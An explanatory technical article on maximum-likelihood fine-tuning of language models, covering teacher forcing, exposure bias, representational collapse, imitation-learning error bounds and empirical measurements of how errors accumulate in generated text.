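# Exposure bias and representational collapse in the maximum-likelihood fine-tuning of pre-trained sequence models

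## Fine-tuning by maximum likelihood and the two ways it can fail

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the standard way to turn a pre-trained language model into a summariser or a chat assistant. Developers collect inputs paired with reference outputs, usually written by people or by a stronger model, and adjust the weights so that the model gives each reference a higher probability. This is maximum-likelihood training, and researchers attribute two failures to it. Exposure bias is the mismatch between training, where the model predicts each word after a correct beginning, and use, where it must continue from its own output, including its mistakes. Representational collapse is damage that fine-tuning does to the general-purpose internal features the model learned in pre-training.

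For example, a model fine-tuned to summarise news might be given an article reporting that a town council voted down a plan to close the library. The reference summary reads "Council rejects plan to close library, which stays open", but the model begins with "Council approves".

### The loss and its correct prefixes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some 10,000 to 100,000 entries. An autoregressive model generates a sequence one token at a time, conditioning each token on the ones before it, which together form the prefix. For an input $x$ and an output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, the probability of the whole output is a product:

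$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the prefix at position $t$. This is the chain rule of probability and it holds exactly, so the factorisation itself gives nothing away. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and that sum, averaged over the training pairs, is the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y^{*}_t \mid x, y^{*}_{<t})$$

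The stars mark reference tokens. Both the token to predict and the prefix before it (a gold prefix) come from the reference.

Suppose that after the article and the word "Council" the model gives "approves" a probability of 0.5 and "rejects", the reference word, 0.3. The loss at that position is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20 nats, and the update raises the probability of "rejects". For the next position, the training code supplies "Council rejects" as the prefix, even though the model gave "approves" a higher probability. This is teacher forcing, which *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) credits to Williams and Zipser (1989). In code, it means offsetting the inputs and targets by one token. In the translation example of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the model receives a start marker followed by the French reference sentence, and its targets are the same sentence followed by an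 end marker.

Teacher forcing persists mostly because it is fast. In a recurrent network, the dominant design until 2017, each hidden state depends on the one before it, so the network must process the sequence one position at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) replaced recurrence with attention, which lets every position draw directly on other positions, and masked out the later ones so that a prediction can depend only on earlier tokens. Because the whole reference exists in advance, this design, the transformer, can compute the loss at every position in a single pass. Training on the model's own tokens loses this advantage, because the model must generate token 40 before it can predict token 41. *Parallel Attention Forcing for Machine Translation* (2022) describes this loss of parallelism in a scheme that feeds back generated output.

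*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) gives another reason to start with gold prefixes. Early in training, a model's own tokens are close to random, so learning from them could be very slow. This is less of a concern for a pre-trained model, which already produces fluent text before fine-tuning, but the computational argument still applies.

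The model has no reference during generation. It picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw from its distribution, appends it to the prefix, and repeats until it produces an end marker. Every prefix after the first step is therefore a model prefix. Beam search reduces the effect of one bad choice by extending several candidate outputs side by side, but in practice it can keep only a few.

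### What pre-training supplies

Pre-training usually applies the same kind of next-token loss to a much larger and more general body of text, though some models learn to fill in deleted spans instead. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, pre-trained models of up to about 8 billion parameters on roughly 1.6 trillion tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on FLAN, a collection of more than 1,800 tasks, and computed the loss only on the target outputs, with the input as context.

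They compared decoder-only and encoder-decoder models. A decoder-only model, now the dominant kind, processes the article and summary as one sequence in a single stack of layers. An encoder-decoder model has two stacks. The encoder processes the article, with every position attending to every other, and the decoder writes the summary while attending to the encoder's output and the tokens it has already written. Both kinds of model generate the summary token by token, so the SFT loss has the same form for both. Before fine-tuning, the encoder-decoder models did badly on tasks given without examples, but afterwards they matched the decoder-only models. This fits the common view that fine-tuning mostly draws out abilities a model already has, though 190,000 steps could also teach it a lot.

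The model stores what it learned in pre-training in its weights, and this learning is reflected in its hidden representations, the vectors of activations that each layer computes for each token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes how the final vector becomes a prediction. The network compresses the input and prefix into one vector $h_t$ of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 numbers. Each vocabulary entry $v$ has an output vector $u_v$ of the same size, and its score is the inner product $\langle h_t, u_v \rangle$. The softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. Contexts with similar continuations end up with nearby vectors, so what the model learns from one context transfers to others that never occurred in training.

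In a decoder-only summariser, the article and the summary share one set of such vectors, while in an encoder-decoder model the encoder computes one set for the article and the decoder computes another for the summary. How useful the vectors are also depends on the layer they come from. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the vectors from every layer of several models as inputs to 32 other tasks, such as classification and clustering. They found that some intermediate layer nearly always did better than the last, by 2% to 16% on average.

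These vectors also hold more information than predicting the next token requires. Researchers show this with linear probes, simple classifiers that they train on frozen vectors to recover some property of the text. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cautions that a successful probe shows that the information is available, but not whether the model uses it. Either way, fine-tuning can destroy this extra information without increasing the summarisation loss.

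### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Maximum likelihood has a second description, which makes it easier to see where the loss applies and where it doesn't. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap between two probability distributions. It is asymmetric, so there are two versions. With $p$ for the data and $q$ for the model:

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)} \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

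The forward divergence averages over the data, the reverse over the model's own samples. Suppose that for articles like the one about the library, half the references continue "Council" with "rejects" and half with "blocks", while the model gives these words 0.9 and 0.1. Then:

$$\text{forward} = 0.5 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

$$\text{reverse} = 0.9 \ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

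If the model is more lopsided, at 0.99 and 0.01, forward KL rises to 1.61 nats, while reverse KL reaches only 0.64. Forward KL heavily penalizes a model for neglecting something that occurs in the data. Reverse KL is the larger of the two when the model gives probability to a word that never occurs. For example, if the model gives "rejects" and "blocks" 0.45 each and the false "approves" 0.10, forward KL is only 0.11 nats and reverse KL is infinite.

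For this reason, forward KL is usually called mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) illustrates the difference by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks. Forward KL keeps some probability wherever the target has some, while reverse KL concentrates on one peak. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) adds that covering everything can leave a model of limited capacity too diffuse. The contrast depends on that limited capacity, because a model flexible enough to match the data exactly would bring both divergences to zero at the same point.

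Minimising the forward KL divergence from the training data to the model is equivalent to maximum likelihood, as Aboulalaâ shows, because the two objectives differ only by the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the weights. For whole sequences, the divergence is a sum over positions that weights each next-token divergence by how often its prefix occurs in the data, so a prefix that never occurs has zero weight. If the references are accurate, "Council approves" never follows an article about a rejection, and the SFT loss places no direct constraint on what the model writes after that prefix.

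A model that matched the data perfectly on every gold prefix would never produce "Council approves" here, so the gap in the loss would do no harm. Real models don't match the data perfectly, and generally no setting of their weights would make them. Exposure bias therefore arises only in imperfect models, and its size should depend on how imperfect they are.

The reverse divergence splits in the same way, except that its prefixes come from the model. For a student model that learns from a teacher model, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* that one can choose whose prefixes to train on (the teacher's or the student's) separately from the divergence (forward or reverse KL), which gives four objectives. SFT on a teacher's outputs uses the teacher's prefixes and a sampled version of forward KL.

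### On-policy and off-policy data

The choice of prefixes has its own vocabulary, borrowed from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions in states. In a language model the prefix together with the input is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy. The survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Model Post-Training*, accordingly calls training data on-policy when the current model sampled it and off-policy when it came from anywhere else. Human references are off-policy, and so are a stronger model's outputs and even samples saved from an earlier version of the same model. (Reinforcement learning also distinguishes offline from online training, which asks whether the dataset is fixed. That is a different question.)

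Ordinary SFT is off-policy. Off-policy data can expose a model to good outputs that it would almost never produce by itself, but cannot directly correct mistakes that the model makes only when continuing its own prefixes.

### Exposure bias

In 2015, Bengio and colleagues described the problem as a "discrepancy" between training and inference. Their main concern was that early mistakes can lead the model into situations that did not occur in training, and then grow quickly. Later that year, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues named the problem exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, which included summarisation among its three test tasks. Both papers cite SEARN, a 2009 algorithm by Hal Daumé III and colleagues that trained models on their own predictions.

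Ranzato and colleagues also objected that the loss scores single words, whereas evaluators score whole outputs with measures such as BLEU, which counts overlapping word sequences. This is a separate problem, since one could correct the problem with the prefixes and still keep the word-level loss.

In the library example, exposure bias concerns the words after "approves", not "approves" itself. The model generated that word after "Council", a correct prefix, and would have made the same mistake in training. It must now continue a summary that announces an approval, based on an article that reports a rejection, and no fine-tuning example contained such a conflict. It may follow the summary and add a second false claim, "which shuts in May", or it may follow the article and still write "which stays open".

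Recent papers describe the mechanism in similar terms. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, stress that teacher forcing resets the input to the reference after every error, so the model never practises recovering. *GRAFT* (2026) makes the same point about models that plan sequences of software tools, where an early wrong tool can disrupt every later step. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, list exposure bias among the intrinsic limits of standard SFT, along with overfitting and limited generalisation.

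All three describe a mechanism, but only half of it follows by definition. Teacher forcing guarantees that training and generation use different prefixes, but not that output gets noticeably worse as a result. A pre-trained model has processed a great deal of text containing errors, contradictions and corrections, so a prefix that is foreign to the fine-tuning data may be familiar from pre-training. The effect of the mismatch on quality therefore has to be measured.

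### Representational collapse and catastrophic forgetting

When a network is trained on one task and then on another, its performance on the first can fall sharply. This is called catastrophic forgetting, an idea usually traced to McCloskey and Cohen (1989). It inspired a related concept, representational collapse. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava et al., 2020) defines this as "the degradation of generalizable representations of pre-trained models during the fine-tuning stage". Unlike forgetting, which concerns performance on earlier tasks, collapse makes the model's hidden vectors less useful across many tasks, including ones it never trained on.

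A pre-trained model's vectors might encode whether a passage is sarcastic. If that information rarely helps predict the next token of a news summary, nothing in the SFT loss preserves it, and fine-tuning may overwrite it even while the summaries improve. Aghajanyan and colleagues point out that movement of the vectors does not prove damage, because adding the same constant to every vector moves each one away from its original without losing any information. They therefore turned to probes.

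A model can forget without its representations collapsing. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) describes experiments that froze different parts of models of up to 1.4 billion parameters during further training. Forgetting was concentrated in the output vectors $u_v$ of tokens that were rare in the new data. These vectors convert $h_t$ into words, so their drift can cause a model to lose an old ability even when $h_t$ is reasonably intact. However, forgetting and collapse may not be entirely separate, since editing the drifted vectors after training recovered less than 5% of what was lost.

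Other papers use the term differently. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) applies "representation collapse" to an early phase of pre-training in which the hidden vectors of different tokens become nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. At that stage, the model does not yet have any general-purpose features to lose. The title of *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the term to models that go through several rounds of training after pre-training.

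Exposure bias concerns the prefixes a model is trained on, and representational collapse concerns what training does to its hidden states, so either can occur without the other. If only the summariser's output vectors are fine-tuned, its hidden states cannot change, but training still uses gold prefixes and the model must still continue from "Council approves". Aghajanyan and colleagues looked for collapse where exposure bias was impossible. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an encoder without a decoder, to label the sentiment of sentences, and then probed its vectors on other classification tasks. Each answer was a single label, so the model never had to continue from its own output. They also fine-tuned summarisers based on the encoder-decoder model BART, but judged those by the overlap between generated and reference summaries, which is weak evidence of whether the hidden states had collapsed.

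## How errors can accumulate when a model continues its own output

Robotics researchers studied exposure bias before it had that name. A program that learns to steer from recordings of an expert driver is trained only on views from the middle of the lane. If it drifts towards the verge, it encounters views that are not in the recordings, where it may steer worse and drift further. The theory of imitation learning, the field that studies such programs, applies to text with few changes.

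### Text generation as imitation learning

An imitation learner is given a record of the states an expert visited and the action the expert took in each. It learns a policy from this record, then follows that policy through states that result from its own actions. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) applies this framework to language models, treating prefixes as states, tokens as actions and whoever wrote the references as the expert. Teacher forcing is then behaviour cloning, the simplest imitation learning method, with a logarithmic loss. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to fit the policy to the expert's actions in the states the expert visited.

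If $\ell_t$ is the loss at position $t$, training and generation differ only in the prefixes over which one averages it:

$$L_{\text{train}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{\text{gold prefixes}}[\ell_t] \qquad L_{\text{gen}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{\text{model prefixes}}[\ell_t]$$

Dividing $L_{\text{train}}$ by the length $T$ gives $\epsilon$, the average loss per step on gold prefixes. If the expert's loss is zero, $L_{\text{gen}}$ is also the regret, the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the expert's.

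Computing $L_{\text{gen}}$ requires something that no fine-tuning dataset contains, namely the expert's next token after every prefix the model might produce, including "Council approves".

### The bounds Tε and T²ε

Suppose that each step has exactly one right token and that a wrong token costs 1. Then $\epsilon$ is the average error rate on gold prefixes. A model that does equally well on its own prefixes makes $T\epsilon$ errors in total. In the worst case, the first error throws the model off for good and every later token is wrong too, so that an error at step $t$ costs $T - t + 1$ steps. The chance that the first error falls at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$, the error rate there on gold prefixes. The expected total is therefore at most

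$$T\epsilon_1 + (T-1)\epsilon_2 + \dots + \epsilon_T \;\le\; T(\epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_T) = T^2\epsilon$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* sketches this derivation. The quadratic bound comes from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), and Arora and colleagues apply it to text as $T\epsilon \le \text{regret} \le T^2\epsilon$.

The lower figure, $T\epsilon$, is better read as a benchmark than as a guarantee. A model that wrongly ends its summary after three tokens can make no further errors, so its total can fall below $T\epsilon$. The quadratic growth can occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) quotes a formula by Kääriäinen (2006) for a sequence-prediction problem in which mistakes grow in proportion to $T^2\epsilon$ when $\epsilon$ is small.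 For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the formula gives about 28.7 mistakes, while $T\epsilon$ is 1.

### How much recovery matters

The distance between the two bounds comes down to what happens after an error. Suppose that a model writing 100 tokens has a 1% chance at each step of going off track, and that once off track it has a chance $r$ at each step of getting back. If $p_t$ is the probability that the output is off track after step $t$, then $p_0 = 0$ and

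$$p_t = 0.01\,(1 - p_{t-1}) + (1 - r)\,p_{t-1}$$

Adding up $p_t$ over all steps gives the expected number of steps off track.

| Chance of recovery per step | Steps off track out of 100 | Steps off track out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.2 | 901 |
| 0.05 | 14.1 | 164 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 47.4 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 9.9 |

Without recovery, making the output ten times longer multiplies the total damage by 24. With any fixed chance $r$ of recovery, $p_t$ levels off at $0.01/(0.01 + r)$, which is just under 5% for $r = 0.2$, and the total damage then grows only in proportion to length. Kääriäinen's formula matches the case $r = 0.01$, where the model recovers only if a second mistake happens to cancel the first.

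All four models in the table have the same error rate on gold prefixes. Teacher forcing never puts a model off track, so $r$ does not affect the training loss, and a developer who looks only at that loss cannot distinguish a model that is off track for 5% of its output from one that is off track for 37%.

Ross and colleagues prove that the total extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$ if a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the cost the expert would incur from there on, and the learner has error rate $\epsilon$ in the states it visits itself. If the expert needs five steps to recover from a mistake, the bound in the 100-step example is 5. But this requires a low error rate in the learner's own states, which behaviour cloning does not ensure. Their algorithm, DAgger, was designed to achieve that low rate by collecting the expert's actions in those states.

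Recovery also helps less in text generation than in driving. A car that returns to its lane is as well placed as before. A model that wrongly writes "approves" in a summary can recover by writing "which stays open", and it then makes fewer false statements, but the first error remains in the summary.

### The argument that long outputs are doomed

If only a flawless output counts, recovery is no help at all. The machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun has made this the basis of a general argument against autoregressive models. If each token has a probability $e$ of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

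$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

LeCun described the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)" in slides quoted by PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the probability of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens with a per-token error rate of $e = 0.01$, and about every 700 with $e = 0.001$. Miranda also notes that the formula assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery. LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

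The recovery condition is the weakest of these for many uses. The chance of 100 tokens without an error is 37% in every row of the table, but the chance that the output is on track at the end is 37% without recovery and 95% with $r = 0.2$. For a written solution to a mathematics problem, the state at the end usually matters most. The writer Gwern made this objection in the discussion under *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, arguing that a model that writes out its reasoning can write a wrong intermediate answer, revise it and finish with the right one, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

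Another participant replied that the text would still drift, because as a sampled text gets longer, it becomes exponentially less probable under the human distribution than a human text of the same length, which takes the model ever further from its training data. The post's author answered that almost any two distributions over long sequences show such a gap, and that different text isn't necessarily worse. This seems right, since two competent human writers would show the same gap. The participant's chess example is a stronger objection. ChatGPT would eventually write that a player had taken the queen when nobody had, and then continue as though it were true. GPT-4 played legal moves for much longer before it also lost track of the board. How well a model recovers from its errors evidently depends on the task and the model.

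The share of flawless outputs also changes if errors are not independent. Suppose 10% of outputs come from hard inputs with a 10% error rate per token, and the other 90% contain no errors. The average error rate is still 1% per token, but 90% of 100-token outputs are flawless, compared with 37% when errors are independent.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, go further and divide tokens into $k$ key ones, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and $n-k$ others whose error rate approaches zero as context builds up:

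$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If $k$ stops growing at some length, the risk stops growing too. They call their framework a synthesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured all three quantities on one benchmark. Their evidence also doesn't establish their conclusion. They mainly cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. If that share stays constant, $k$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the decay is still exponential, only slower.

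Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, accept the formula as a description of unaided generation, but point out that it assumes an accurate next-token predictor. With such a predictor, a program that checks each step and backtracks after an error could get correct long outputs from the same model. Miranda proposes using a proof checker to test whether success rates at different lengths fit $(1-e)^n$ or a two-state model with recovery like the one above.

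### Does the quadratic bound hold for log loss?

The $T^2\epsilon$ bound has conditions too. Ross and colleagues require the cost of each step to lie between 0 and 1, and the training loss to be at least as large as the error rate. Arora and colleagues adopt the condition on the loss, but they measure both $\epsilon$ and the regret with a log ratio. This makes $\ell_t$ the forward KL divergence at one position, with $p$ for the expert and $q$ for the model, which has no upper limit. Consider a model that makes an error with probability 0.01 at the first of 100 steps and is perfect on every later gold prefix. Its total training loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so $T^2\epsilon$ is about 1 nat. Suppose that after an error the model gives the expert's next token a probability of only 0.7% at every step. Each of the remaining 99 steps then has a loss of about 5 nats, so the regret is roughly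 0.01 × 99 × 5, or 5 nats, which is five times the supposed maximum.

The log ratio can also be too small. If the expert uses two words equally often and the model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the model's probability for each word is off by 0.1, but the log ratio is only 0.02 nats.

The quadratic bound is therefore not proven for the regret that Arora and colleagues measure. If that regret grows faster than $T\epsilon$, the model still does worse on its own prefixes than on gold ones, but the regret is not guaranteed to stay within $T^2\epsilon$. This affects how to interpret their measurements on GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

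### Why a perfect fit leaves no exposure bias

Log loss has a different advantage, which is that it adds up exactly over a sequence. By the chain rule, the divergence between whole sequences is the sum of the divergences at each position on gold prefixes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{\text{gold prefixes}}[\ell_t] = T\epsilon$$

If this total is zero, the model's outputs have exactly the same distribution as the references, so only imperfect models can have exposure bias. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the chain rule the most tempting defence of next-token prediction, because it applies to any distribution over sequences.

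A close but imperfect fit also limits accumulated errors. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If the total KL divergence is 0.02 nats per sequence, no kind of failure, including those caused by accumulated errors, can be more than 10 percentage points more common in the model's outputs than in the references. At 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token sequence has a total of 1 nat and the limit rises to 71 points, which is a very weak guarantee. The bound is therefore useful for long sequences only if the total stays small as length grows.

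### When more length does no harm

Dylan Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that it can. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result in terms of the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero for identical distributions and at most 2. If $\Pi$ is a finite set of candidate models and training uses $n$ reference sequences, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

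$$D_H^2(p, q) \le \frac{2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The output length $T$ does not appear in this bound. For any measure that scores a whole output between 0 and 1, the model's expected score is at most $D_H$ lower than the expert's. If $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$ is 1,000 and there are 100,000 references, the difference is at most 0.14, whether the outputs have 100 tokens or 10,000.

The guarantee is compatible with the quadratic bound because $\epsilon$ depends on length. A longer reference contains more tokens, and a model that uses the same weights at every position can learn from all of them. The error per token then falls roughly as $1/T$, so $T\epsilon$ stays about constant.

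The result depends on demanding conditions, however. The references must be independent draws from a single process, the set of candidates must contain that process exactly, and training must find the candidate with the highest likelihood. The complexity of the candidate set must not grow with length. The score must apply to the output as a whole. If it counts wrong steps instead, the possible loss again grows with $T$, though linearly. Taken literally, the bound is also far too loose for large models. With 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 89 billion, and no fine-tuning set has close to that many references. The result still shows that teacher forcing need not produce errors that grow with length.

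### When the model cannot match the data

The condition most likely to fail is that the candidates include the true process. It can fail, for instance, when a small model learns from a much larger one. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that when it fails, maximum likelihood can pick a model whose squared Hellinger distance from the data exceeds that of the best candidate by a factor proportional to $T$. Every objective that sums a loss over single tokens can have the same linear growth.

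*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. The outputs are sequences of zeros and ones, here 10,000 digits long. For almost every input, the true sequence is a series of fair coin flips, but for one input in 10,000 it is all ones. The model has a single parameter between 0 and 1, which it applies to both kinds of input. When the parameter is 0, the model predicts fair flips for every input, which is correct except on the rare input. When it is 1, the model gives a 73% probability that the next digit is a one on the rare input, but it also gives 50.25% instead of the correct 50% on all the others.

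The maximum-likelihood setting is 1. Its improvement on the rare input adds up over 10,000 tokens, which lowers the average log loss by 0.38 nats despite the input's rarity. The slight bias on all other inputs raises the average by only 0.125 nats. Yet this bias adds about 25 extra ones to almost every sequence, or half a standard deviation, and more data would not remove it. The squared Hellinger distance is about 0.06, compared with 0.0002 for the other setting.

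The example does not show exposure bias, because its tokens do not depend on the prefix, whether gold or generated by the model. Output that gets worse with length is therefore weak evidence of exposure bias unless researchers also compare gold and model prefixes.

A learner with unlimited computing time could keep the factor constant at any length. For binary models with fixed features, Jiang and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can reduce it from $T$ to $\sqrt{T}$, or to the number of parameters if that is smaller, up to constants. The example has only one parameter, so with enough data their algorithm comes within a constant multiple of the best possible error. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, they also prove that no efficient algorithm that must return a model from the same set can improve on $\sqrt{T}$ when the number of parameters is unrestricted. Neither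 result covers transformers that learn their own features.

### When teacher forcing never learns the right predictor

The errors described so far come from a predictor that is at least nearly right on gold prefixes. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe tasks on which teacher forcing fails to produce such a predictor. Their test case is the path-star graph, in which several separate paths lead out from one central node. The model receives a shuffled list of the graph's edges, along with the central node and a goal at the end of one path, and must write out the path to the goal.

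Suppose the paths are 7→12→31→5 and 7→40→18→22, and the goal is 22. The correct answer is "7, 40, 18, 22". Two edges lead out of 7, and choosing between them requires following a path to its end, most simply by tracing back from 22 to 18 to 40. The later nodes are much easier to predict because, given the gold prefix "7, 40", the model only has to look up the one edge that leads out of 40.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned it, the loss on the later nodes is close to zero, and training on them no longer helps the model learn to trace back. It has to learn that from the first choice alone, which is right only if every step of the trace is right. With ten possible operations for each of five steps, there are 100,000 combinations, and nothing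 indicates how close any of the 99,999 wrong ones is to the right one.

Experiments by Bachmann and Nagarajan support this. They trained two models from scratch, a small transformer and a Mamba model (which uses recurrence instead of attention), and fine-tuned the pre-trained GPT-2 Large. Each model trained on 200,000 graphs until it fitted them perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape with $d$ paths, accuracy was about $1/d$, the same as guessing. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models followed the path from that node to its end nearly 100% of the time, except on graphs with many paths, where training was difficult.

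The model makes its decisive mistake right after the central node. The prefix there is the same in training and generation, so the mismatch between gold and model prefixes cannot explain the mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no checking program could extract a plan from such a model. In this small task, a program could still retry until the last node matched the goal, but it would then be doing the search that the model had failed to learn.

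Two changes to training support their explanation. Reversing the answer, so that it starts from the goal, lets the model find each node with a simple lookup, and even models trained from scratch then solved the task. Replacing the gold prefix with uninformative dummy tokens removes the cheat. Most models then could not fit the training data, but models did learn to find the path on some of the easier graphs.

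A later paper, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), interprets the partial success with dummy tokens as further evidence that teacher forcing is at fault.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* also notes, however, that this method did not work consistently. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites a proof that decoder-only models can express a solution, so the architecture is not the obstacle, but it leaves open whether teacher forcing can find one.

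In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept teacher forcing but changed the training data. In part of the training set, they inserted a later stretch of the path before the first choice, enclosed in special markers. A model that has just written "18" can then find 40 with a single lookup. On graphs with 2, 5 and 20 short paths, accuracy rose from 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05 to 1.00, even when the model generated the answer without the inserted stretch. A model trained with teacher forcing can therefore learn the task if the training sequences present the steps in a workable order. Longer paths were harder. With two paths of length 10, accuracy stayed at about 0.50 in ordinary generation and reached 0.91 only when the model first wrote a later part of the path itself.

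## How large exposure bias is in trained models

In theory, exposure bias could be almost any size, because it depends heavily on how well a model recovers from its errors. Some researchers who tried to measure it concluded that it is probably overestimated, while others found over 60% more error than models make when given gold prefixes.

These studies were partly measuring different things. If a researcher makes the library summariser continue from "Council approves" and it writes nonsense, the model is sensitive to a bad prefix, but it might almost never write that prefix by itself. To measure how far it drifts in practice, the researcher has to let it write freely and compare its behaviour on its own prefixes with its behaviour on gold ones. Even real drift need not harm the output, since a summary can differ from every reference and still be accurate. Measuring harm takes human ratings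 or a count of false statements.

### Giving a model gold prefixes

If model prefixes do harm, a model should write better when it continues from gold ones. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested this on a transformer that they had trained from scratch on about 50 million words of Wikipedia. (The final version of 2021 has the title *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*.) They gave the model the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by a prefix of 20 to 60 tokens. In one condition this prefix came from the article, and in the other the model had written it. The model then wrote 20 more tokens, which the researchers scored against real Wikipedia text. Their metric is a ratio:

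$$\frac{\text{score after gold prefixes}}{\text{score after model prefixes}}$$

The ratio was between 0.998 and 1.003 for BLEU and never exceeded 1.008 for four other measures of quality and diversity, so gold prefixes improved the output by less than 1%. The gain hardly changed with prefix length, even at 100 tokens. Human raters also saw little difference. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated text generated after gold prefixes 0.02 to 0.04 points higher for quality and 0.11 to 0.13 points higher for consistency with the prefix. Part of the consistency gap probably comes from the prefixes themselves, because it is hard to be consistent with a muddled text.

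He et al. also checked that their method could detect the effect of bad prefixes. When they shuffled the words of the gold prefixes, the BLEU ratio rose to 1.06 for 20-token prefixes and 1.10 for 60-token ones. Replacing 30% of the tokens with random ones also reduced measured quality by about 10%. The model was therefore sensitive to bad prefixes, but the prefixes it generated were not bad enough to make much difference.

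In a further test, the model generated text after the shuffled prefix before scoring began. The more text it generated, the less damage the shuffling did. He et al. call this self-recovery and suggest that it keeps errors from building up.

Recovering from shuffled words is easier than recovering from a false statement, because the model only has to return to fluent English. BLEU does not measure factual accuracy, and the raters did not assess it. One of the paper's samples continues an article about the Australian air officer Frank Headlam. Given a model-generated prefix, the model described him teaching at "Moth City" and flying Japanese Zero fighters. A summariser that recovered only its fluency might follow a false "Council approves" with several fluent sentences about the approval.

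He and colleagues' second metric compares the model's next-token distribution with the true one, on gold prefixes and on model prefixes. Nobody knows the true distribution for human text, so they used a 16-layer transformer in place of the human writer and trained a 4-layer one on text it generated. The smaller model's predictions were 0.1% to 2.7% further from the larger one's on model prefixes than on gold ones, depending on prefix length and the distance measure. On shuffled prefixes, they were nearly 90% further away than on gold ones. These percentages are relative to the error on gold prefixes, which was already large. On real Wikipedia text, the smaller model had a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) of 84, compared with 24 for the larger one.

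A low ratio also doesn't mean that a model writes well. He et al. point out that a model that ignores the prefix and picks each word by its overall frequency would have no exposure bias.

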